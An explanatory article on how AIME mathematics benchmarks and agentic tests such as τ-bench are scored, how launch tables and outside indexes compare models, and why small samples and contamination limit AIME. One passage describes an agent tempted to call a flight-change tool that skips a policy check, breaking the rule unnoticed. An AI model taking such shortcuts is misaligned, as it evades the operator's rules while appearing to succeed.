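# Why language models' mathematics scores and agentic performance can diverge

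## What does AIME ask of a model, and what does an agentic task ask?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to answer questions, and also as agents, with software that lets them search, edit files or change records. Developers test both uses. A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of self-contained questions, scored only on the final answers. In an agentic task, the model acts through tools over several steps and is scored on the result it leaves. Announcements of new models often include both kinds of score, and a model that gains a lot on one kind sometimes gains little on the other, partly because the tasks themselves differ.

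### The mathematics paper

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for school students that the Mathematical Association of America has run since 1983. Entrants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer scores zero, even if the working was good. Through 2026 there were two papers a year, AIME I and an alternate, AIME II, for students who could not make the first date. The alternate date is being dropped from 2027, so there will presumably be 15 new problems a year instead of 30.

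Invitations to AIME go to at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12, two preliminary contests. The median entrant still solved only 6 of the 15 problems on each of the 2025 and 2026 papers. Scores on older papers were lower. The score distribution for the MAA's *2010 AIME I* has an average of 4.124, with three perfect scores and 316 zeros. About the top 11% of entrants in 2026 went on to the national olympiads, according to the MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026). Students there write six proofs over two days, which a person has to read.

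AIME became a standard test of reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, probably in large part because no person has to grade it. (Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer.) Every answer is an integer, so a program can check it at no cost and without judgement. Blind guessing succeeds once in a thousand tries, compared with once in four on a typical multiple-choice test. New exams came out every year, so at least some of the questions were too recent to be in a model's training data. The difficulty was also about right for the models of the time. On the *AIME* leaderboard from Vals AI, an evaluation company that ran the test on nearly a hundred models, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o solves about 14% of the problems, while two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, solve 71% and 74%. Leading models now score so close to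 full marks that Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases.

The procedure is simple. Vals AI sent the model one question at a time, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and a program then compared the boxed number with the key. The set held 60 questions, from the 2024 and 2025 papers. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* does the same job with the 30 problems of the 2026 papers. These are small numbers: on a single 15-question paper, one lucky answer moves the score by nearly 7 percentage points. Vals AI therefore ran every model eight times on every question and reported the average, known as pass@1, the average share of tasks solved on a single attempt. If a model gets question $i$ right in $c_i$ of $n$ runs, and there are $N$ questions, then

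$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}.$$

A question the model solves in six of eight runs counts as three quarters of a correct answer. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each question's score, but the sample is still only 60 questions.

Scores also depend on how long the model works before it answers. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls this, either a scale of levels or an on/off switch. With thinking off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.9% on Vals AI's test and used about 1,300 tokens (word fragments) per question. With thinking on, it scored 95.4% and used about 17,700. The amount of work seems to matter more than the setting itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its September 2025 preview, produced around 17,000 tokens per question under both settings, and its two scores were close, at 51.5% and 49.8%.

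### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To cancel a booking or open a file it needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools, prompts, memory and step limits. Scaffold and model pass text back and forth in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model an instruction: the user's request, any standing rules, and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces output, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function with particular arguments.
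3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold runs it.
4. The scaffold appends the result, which may be an error, to the earlier text and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model decides on its next step in the light of what came back, and the cycle repeats.
6. The loop stops when the model writes a message with no further tool call, or when it reaches a limit in the scaffold.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes essentially this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. In a conversation with a customer, sending a message ends the agent's turn but not the task, and the loop resumes when the customer replies. The cycle goes back to ReAct, a 2022 prompting method that *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) credits with joining reasoning to action in a cycle of thought, action and observation.

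Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, give the loop a compact mathematical form. At step $t$ the model has a history $h_t$ of everything it has seen and done. It produces some reasoning $z_t$ and then an action $a_t$, with probability

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

In an agentic task, the model cannot see the true state of the environment and learns about it only from the results of its actions. An AIME question is a degenerate case of the same formula. The history is the question, the reasoning is the working, and the only action is the boxed answer. The loop ends after one turn, with no hidden state and no observations.

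A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps in one attempt at a task. In its engineering guidance on agent tests, Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. Engineers often call the scaffold a harness. This can be confusing because Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets the tasks, records the steps and grades the results.

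There are several kinds of agentic tests. In customer-service tests, the model helps a simulated customer, using a rule book and a database. Software-repair tests give it a code repository and a description of a fault, then run the project's tests on the repaired code. In terminal tests, the model types commands to complete a task, such as configuring a server. In computer-use tests, it works from screenshots, using mouse clicks and keystrokes. Office-work tests assign professional tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet or a briefing, and the result is graded by reviewers or against a marking scheme.

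### One problem and one request

Here is a short problem in the style of the easier AIME questions: *how many positive integers n up to 1,050 make n(n + 1) a multiple of 210?*

Since 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, each of those four primes must divide the product *n*(*n* + 1). One of two consecutive integers is always even, so 2 always divides the product. 3 divides it when it divides either *n* or *n* + 1, so two of the possible remainders of *n* work, and the same holds for 5 and 7. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 suitable values of *n* in every block of 105 consecutive integers. There are ten such blocks up to 1,050, so the answer is 80. The question contains everything the solver needs except some school number theory.

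Suppose an AI agent handles an airline's customer support, and a customer asks to move her flight from New York to Seattle from Friday to Saturday. The rules in this example follow the airline policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, except for the identity check, which comes from the retail half of the test. The airline policy only requires the agent to obtain a user ID and a reservation number.

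The agent asks for the customer's email address, or her name and ZIP code, and looks her up. It fetches the reservation and finds that her ticket is basic economy and that she bought it this morning, neither of which she mentioned. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but another clause lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. So she cannot change her flight, but she can cancel and buy a ticket for Saturday. The agent searches Saturday's flights, explains the situation, lists the details with the price, and waits for an explicit yes. Then it cancels the old reservation, books the new one, and tells her what she has paid and when to expect the refund.

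| | Competition problem | Rebooking request |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied at the start | The complete question and the form of the answer | A one-line request, a rule book, a set of tools |
| Left to find out | An argument that leads to the number | Who the customer is, what ticket she holds, which rules apply, which flights exist, what she will accept |
| Other parties | None | A customer whose replies can differ from run to run |
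| Slips along the way | Harmless if the model corrects them before it answers | Can change the customer's records at once |
| What the grader checks | Whether the answer is 80 | Whether the database ends in the right state and the customer has the facts she needs |

The only mathematics in the rebooking is adding up fares. The agent also has to reason from two clauses of the policy together, and to notice that it needs the ticket type and time of purchase before it can apply either one. It can be tempted to skip these steps because the flight-change tool in τ-bench does not check the basic economy rule. An agent that calls the tool immediately will get no error message and will satisfy the customer, even if the change breaks the rule.

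Tests differ in how much the model has to look up. Yao and colleagues at Sierra put the whole rule book in the prompt, so the agent only has to pick out the clause that applies. In the banking tasks of *τ³-Bench*, Sierra's 2026 successor to that test, the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant policy, and often has to read them to learn that a tool exists.

### Matching an answer and matching a database

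Grading the competition problem only requires checking whether the final answer is 80. The reasoning doesn't affect the score, so a model gets credit for reaching 80 through a faulty count and none for a good argument that ends in 81.

For the rebooking, τ-bench multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct changes would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, such as a price the customer asked for. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. If it tells the customer she is now on Saturday's flight but never makes the booking, it scores 0. It also scores 0 if it takes the shortcut through the flight-change tool. An agent that cancels the Friday ticket and then fails to book Saturday's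 flight gets the same 0 as one that did nothing, although it leaves the customer worse off.

This method misses some policy breaches. If the agent had cancelled and rebooked correctly without waiting for the customer's yes, it would have broken the policy and still scored 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows further checks, including whether particular actions occur in the trajectory and whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true. For its telephone-support tasks, where the customer also has to press buttons on a simulated phone, it grades only on conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

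A database comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues therefore gave the language model that plays the customer hidden instructions that specify the customer's preferences, down to which card to pay with. The customer's wording still varies between runs, so they ran each task at least three times and averaged the results. This average is pass@1, the same metric used for AIME.

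An answer key is much harder to write for an agentic task than for a mathematics exam. An AIME key is 15 integers that any strong student can check. For τ-bench, someone had to work out, task by task, what the rule book permits and what the database should look like afterwards. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities, but four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined still came from typos or unclear customer instructions. The airline tasks had more problems. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 and drops the rest for faults such as answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids it to cancel. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the airline, retail and telephone-support sets. Airline scores from before those corrections include some failures caused by faulty answer keys.

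## How are claims about a new model made and checked?

When developers release a model, they usually publish a launch table comparing its benchmark scores with those of older and competing models. They decide which benchmarks and competitors to include, how much reasoning effort each model may use and what tools it has. Footnotes list the test conditions that differ between scores. Outside organisations then run their own tests.

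### One launch table, row by row

The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a November 2026 model. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are earlier Anthropic models, GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's, and Gemini 4 Carbon is Google's. All figures are percentages except one line of Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons, as in chess.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
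|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1, xhigh effort | 45.5 | 32.4, xhigh effort | 41.1, medium effort | 42.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 56.3 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 31.4 | 53.9 | 41.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6; Mythos 5.2: 75.3 | 58.7 | 52.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3, Mythos 5.2 | 67.6, no safeguards | 61.7, Mythos 5.1 | – | 61, GPT-6 Cyber |
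| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6, Mythos 5.2 | 81.3, no safeguards | 78.3, Mythos 5.1 | – | – |
| De novo binder design (proteins) | 85.1, Mythos 5.2 | 82.6, no safeguards | 79.1, Mythos 5.1 | – | – |
| WANDR (search, relaxed score) | 82.1 | 72.3 | 68.7 | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use, part of the offline set) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9 | 39.4 | 27.6 | – | 29.8 |
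| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work), marking scheme | 66.1 | 61.2 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | 1785 | 1800 | 1669 | 1611 | 1569 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | 41.3, high effort | 21.3 | 17.9 | – | 20.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 74.2 | 67.7 | 65.6 | – | 57.2 |
| Chartography (reading charts, no tools) | 73.4 | 64.4 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 |

In the first row, the size of Fable 5.2's lead depends heavily on which model it is compared with. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of 132 coding tasks, each testing whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 by nearly 17 points, but it beats Opus 5.5, another existing Anthropic model, by fewer than four. Anthropic runs each model at its highest effort setting by default. Here both Fable models ran at xhigh, one step below max, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran only at medium,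 so the row may understate what Carbon can do. Fable 5.2 also leads on the other coding test, FrontierSWE, but Carbon leads on AutomationBench.

Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 with safeguards that send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable Opus models. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2 for such work. In both cybersecurity rows and the protein row, the Fable column gives Mythos's score, and an ordinary Fable customer would presumably see a lower one. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks for an agent working in a terminal, is the only row with scores for both models, and they differ by less than a point.

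According to a footnote, the labs' CyScenarioBench scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber means very little. CVE Rediscovery, the protein test and WANDR have no competitor scores, so they can only show progress among Anthropic's own models. Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks.

The OSWorld row covers part of an offline set of tasks from version 2.1, so Anthropic's 79.5% is not directly comparable with the 72.6% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The large jump on RoboDojo Sim comes from Anthropic's internal tests. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 satisfies more of the marking scheme than any other model in the table, but Opus 5.5 has a higher Elo rating, which also reflects the quality of the analysis and presentation. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index is nearly double the next best.

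Only the last two benchmarks resemble AIME in asking self-contained questions, and the models had tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions. The table has no row for mathematics. By contrast, the opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and describes the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

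### The outside testers

Two outside organisations reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra was the most intelligent model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for developers and buyers, reported in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Fable 5.1. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Both indexes average over many tests, but they use different tests and methods.

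Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run models themselves on fixed sets of tests. Vals AI has tests for particular professions, such as law and finance, as well as the AIME runs described earlier. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks, collects results on others, and combines them all into one estimate of overall ability. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a range of tasks take skilled people, then reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests models on agentic benchmarks with more than one scaffold and publishes cost alongside accuracy.

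The US and UK governments also test models, the US through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its Department of Commerce and the UK through its AI Security Institute. Both bodies focus on abilities that affect national security, such as hacking, and developers have given both access to some models before release. CAISI has also tested some models on both mathematics and agentic tasks.

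Private testers sometimes get early access as well. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), Artificial Analysis said that it had "supported" Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation of Fable 5.1. It also partnered with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark for office work with visual files. These ties are worth knowing about, though they haven't obviously improved any company's results. Google's newest model scored one point below Fable 5.2 on the joint benchmark.

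Artificial Analysis tries to test every model under the same conditions. It gives plain instructions without worked examples, lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and retries up to 30 times when a connection fails. In several agentic tests, all the models use Stirrup, the company's own scaffold. On AA-Briefcase, which the company also built, an agent gets up to 500 turns in a sandbox without internet access. Other language models do much of the grading on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit any bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family.

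Effort settings can matter more than the choice of developer. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at max effort. The average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

Some of these outside results overlap with Anthropic's launch table. On FrontierCode 2.0, Artificial Analysis measured 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, both close to Anthropic's figures. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it measured 59% for Opus 5.5, in line with Anthropic's 58.7%, but 63% for GPT-6 Astra, five points below the score in Anthropic's table. The lower score put GPT-6 Astra behind Carbon, which trails it in the launch table but had the top score on this test in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

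The results for AutomationBench look much further apart. Anthropic's table lists Carbon at 53.9%. Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on AutomationBench-AA, where the previous leader had 78%, so Carbon must have scored at least about 78%. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks and gives partial credit for each objective completed, but gives zero for any task in which the agent breaks something it should have left alone. The different tasks and scoring probably account for most of the gap.

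### The Intelligence Index, version by version

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis has revised it many times, and the changes show what the company thought was worth measuring. In August 2025, version 2.1 replaced AIME 2024 and an older mathematics test with AIME 2025. The first two agentic benchmarks were added in September. In January 2026, version 4.0 removed three tests that the best models had largely mastered: AIME 2025, a multiple-choice knowledge test and a programming-puzzle test. Their replacements covered professional work, physics research and factual recall.

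In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index and described it as a shift towards agentic work. Three agentic tests made up half of the index: professional tasks (20%), terminal work (16%) and customer service in banking (14%). The company also dropped a test of instruction-following because it was saturated, meaning that the leading models all scored near the maximum and the test no longer separated them.

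In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted its priority to held-out tests, whose tasks or answers are not public, so that developers could not game the index by training on them. Version 4.2 gave these tests more weight, added AA-Briefcase and removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions. Version 4.3 replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which has a private test set, and moved to a newer Terminal-Bench. The agentic share of the index fell to 40% in both versions, even though private testing increased.

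Version 5.0 followed on 27 October. Version 5.0.1, in use since November, has the same weights, with improved grading for the physics test:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Agentic | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for long office projects | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows across business apps | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | No | No |
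| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks from a command line | 10% | Yes | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research in a terminal | 15% | Yes | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | No | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts, and loses credit for wrong guesses | 15% | No | Yes |
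| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-written exam questions | 10% | No | No |

The agentic tests make up 15 + 5 + 15 + 10 + 15 = 60% of the index. CritPt is borderline because models can run Python code while they work on its problems, but the grader only checks the answer. That makes it closer to AIME with a calculator than to the flight rebooking. Counting it would raise the agentic share to 70%. The held-out tests also add up to 60%, but only 35% of the index is both agentic and held out. No test is devoted to mathematics.

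### Scores from different versions

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at the start of September, 53 later that month and 57 at the end of October. The model was the same throughout. If $s_j(m)$ is the score of model $m$ on test $j$, and $w_{v,j}$ is the weight of that test in version $v$, the index is

$$I_v(m) = \sum_j w_{v,j}\, s_j(m).$$

A new version of the index changes the test weights and often the tests themselves, so $I_v(m)$ can change even if the model hasn't. The new tests also tend to be harder. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. Any strong model will score lower on the remaining 40 than on the original 70.

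Converting scores between versions is hard because they don't all drop by the same amount. The gap between two models $a$ and $b$ is $\sum_j w_{v,j}\,(s_j(a) - s_j(b))$, which depends on where each model is strong. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by five points at the start of September, but the two tied at 53 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), dated 30 September, also showed Google's model tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four weeks later, on version 5.0, Argon was seven points behind. Comparing Fable 5's 60 in June with GPT-6 Astra's 57 in October would suggest that the older model was better, but on version 4.3 Fable 5 scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

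Smaller revisions can also change scores. Opus 5.5 and Carbon each gained a point between late October and mid-November, perhaps because of the new physics grading. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index with one continuous scale for comparisons over time.

Even within a version, two models with the same total can be good at different things. Raschka, who tracks these scores by category, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

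### The ranking in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 is first on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which places it five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at 57. Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). All three ran at their highest effort settings. Fable costs an average of $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes, compared with $6.44 and about 21 minutes for Neon.

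A one-point difference on the index is small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, so each task is worth about 0.2 points. Solving five more tasks would more than close the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon. Higher effort doesn't always improve scores. On GDP.pdf, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh.

Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index, in which the leading models run in their own developers' coding agents. Neon scores 59 in Google's Antigravity, and Fable 5.2 scores 58 in Claude Code. Neon's lead is too small to mean much, but the four-point gap between the two models on the main index does not appear here. Each score reflects both the model and its coding agent, and Fable ran at the xhigh setting instead of max.

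GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better coding. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in the same release, scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because its score fell 14 points on a test of questions about code, where it more often left out key facts. OpenAI's claim may still hold for other kinds of coding, and both models are cheap for their scores.

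Models also rank differently on different science benchmarks. On 17 November, the day before Neon's results came out, GPT-6.2 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent carries out research tasks in a terminal. Fable 5.2 led on CritPt, where a model must give the right answer to a physics problem, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

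## How much can an AIME score still show?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it needed a harder mathematics test than the usual ones. Leading models already did so well on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) that neither set separated them, as OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME papers, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Vals AI's results on its fixed set of 60 questions show how scores rose from there:

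| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 14.0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 74.0% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98.1% |

Scores on the 2026 AIME are just as high. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 97%. In July 2026, Moon gave Claude Fable 5 each of the 30 questions once for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), and it got them all right.

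Very small models now score nearly as high as the leading ones. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) report 94% on AIME 2026 for a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained it almost entirely on mathematics, using a tenth to a thousandth of the computation used to train the models that match it. Outside mathematics, Limite may misread a request or replace it with a similar-looking mathematical task, so it would presumably do very badly at agentic tasks such as rebooking a flight.

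### Crowding at the top

The top twelve models on Vals AI's list scored between 95.4% and 98.1%, a difference of less than two questions out of 60. Four of them tied at 95.6%, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, although Opus cost more than five times as much per token.

Models with nearly equal AIME scores can be far apart on harder mathematics. GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by one point on Vals AI's AIME test. Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 95% and Opus 4.6 47% on the six proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Writing a proof is a somewhat different skill from finding a number, so the two tests don't measure exactly the same thing. But both models scored too close to the maximum on AIME for a large gap to appear. AIME also can't show further progress by a model that already scores 30 out of 30.

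### The error from having thirty questions

Suppose a model would solve a fraction $p$ of all the questions that the contest might have included. Its score on one question is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average over $n$ independent questions has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and $p$:

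$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $n = 30$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/30} \approx 0.055$, or 5.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 100%. With only 15 new questions a year from 2027, the standard error would be 7.7 points. For a model at 97%, reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,160 questions, or nearly 40 years of papers at the old rate of 30 questions a year.

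Asking each question several times removes only part of this error. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving question $i$, and let it try every question $k$ times. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk}.$$

The first term reflects which questions happened to be on the exam, and more attempts don't change it. The second reflects luck on individual attempts, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. A model that always solves 80% of the possible questions and solves each of the others half the time has a true rate of 90%. Its standard error is 5.5 points with one attempt per question and 3.9 points with eight, and it never falls below 3.7 points. If the model always solved 90% of the questions and always failed the rest, more attempts would not reduce the standard error.

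Published error bars don't always include the first term. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collected four answers per question and divided $p(1-p)$ by the total number of answers. For 30 questions at 90%, that gives a standard error of 2.7 points. This is reasonable for how much the score would vary if the model took the same exam again, but too small for predicting its score on a different exam. Moon instead treated the question as the unit. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 137 correct answers in 150 attempts, five on each question, and Moon's 95% interval ran from 81% to 99%. Counting the attempts as 150 separate questions would have given roughly 87% to 96%, an interval about half as wide.

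The standard-error formula doesn't work for a perfect score because it gives an error of zero. A better method is to find the highest true failure rate $q$ at which 30 correct answers in a row would still be plausible. The probability of that run is $(1-q)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 9.5%, so a model that fails nearly one question in ten could still occasionally get full marks. Moon's two-sided interval for Fable 5 is slightly wider, with a lower end of 88.4%. It overlaps heavily with the interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which got 28 out of 30.

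### Old questions in new training data

AIME questions and answers are public, so they can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. MathArena, a testing project based at ETH Zurich, tries to avoid this by running models within hours or days of a contest, and it marks any model released after the contest date. It gives models no tools on AIME and averages the scores of four answers per question instead of taking a vote.

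To look for contamination, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Because one year's exam may be easier, they also plotted the scores of human entrants at the same percentile in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the human scores predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students. Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark* also reported that models tended to do better on the 2024 questions than the 2025 ones, but it didn't adjust for difficulty.

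New AIME exams aren't entirely free of contamination either. Balunovic and colleagues found eight AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, but these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results. The signs that models later memorised some of that exam are more worrying. At low effort, Claude Sonnet answered two of the 2025 questions correctly in about ten tokens each, which leaves no room for working. The questions in the same positions on the 2026 exam took it 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon treats this as a warning sign, not as proof that the 2026 exam is uncontaminated.

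Some of the leakage comes through public training sets. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) checked 135 AIME problems against the training data for DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, and found 53 overlaps. Removing these and two further overlaps left only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023. Developers can filter such questions out, as Prignano and colleagues did for Limite, but the filter has to be up to date. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for Metis-1.6, reports that its filter list predates AIME 2025 and 2026, and that its model does best relative to its rivals on such recent contests.

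### Python, votes and prompts

AIME is easier for a model that can run code. In April, OpenAI (2025) reported that its small reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with Python and 92.7% without it. OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores obtained with tools to those obtained without them.

Running code can make an AIME problem much easier. Problem 15 from 2025 asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*), none larger than 3⁶, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it without code when Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* came out, but a short program can check all 729³ triples, about 387 million. Epoch AI told readers to disregard the Python scores that xAI had published for Grok 4, even though xAI had paid for the review.

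Scores also rise if the model can answer many times and submit its most common answer. With one answer per question, o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024. A majority vote of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and picking from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A vote helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model reaches the right number in 40% of its attempts and spreads its errors over many other numbers, a vote of 64 will almost always be correct. If it usually makes the same mistake, the vote will select that wrong answer. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, readers commonly missed that OpenAI's bar charts showed the gain from voting as a shaded area.

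The wording and format of the prompt can also affect the score, especially for a partly trained model. Prignano and colleagues tested an early version of Limite with and without a marker, placed at the end of the prompt, that opens the model's reasoning. The marker raised its AIME 2026 score from 8% to 34% but lowered its GSM8K score from 63% to 46%. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in their prompt were poorly suited to GSM8K. Prompts can affect finished models' scores as well. A short prompt from xAI raised Grok 4's score on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from 12% to 21%.

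### What AIME was good for, and still is

These problems mattered less when scores were far apart. GPT-4o and o1 were 62 points apart on AIME 2024. Even if the two models had taken different exams, the standard error of that gap would have been only about 10 points, and contamination on the scale that MathArena usually found could not have closed it. The improvement also appeared on newer contests, so the higher AIME scores reflected a real advance in mathematical problem-solving. On HMMT 2025, models from before September 2024 scored below 10%, while the best reasoning models later passed 90%.

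The AIME score was also a fair guide to how models would rank on other contests. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 80% between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest run at Carnegie Mellon.

Artificial Analysis removed AIME from its Intelligence Index in January 2026, but the test is still useful for small models and for research on training methods. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), for example, uses the 2025 and 2026 exams and averages 32 runs. When researchers compare two versions of a model on the same exam, both get the same hard questions, so much of the error from question choice cancels out. The test is also cheap. Moon's 30 answers cost about $6.50 in total from Fable 5 and about 70 cents from GPT-5.6 Terra, and a program can mark them exactly at no extra cost.

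### The harder tests that replaced it

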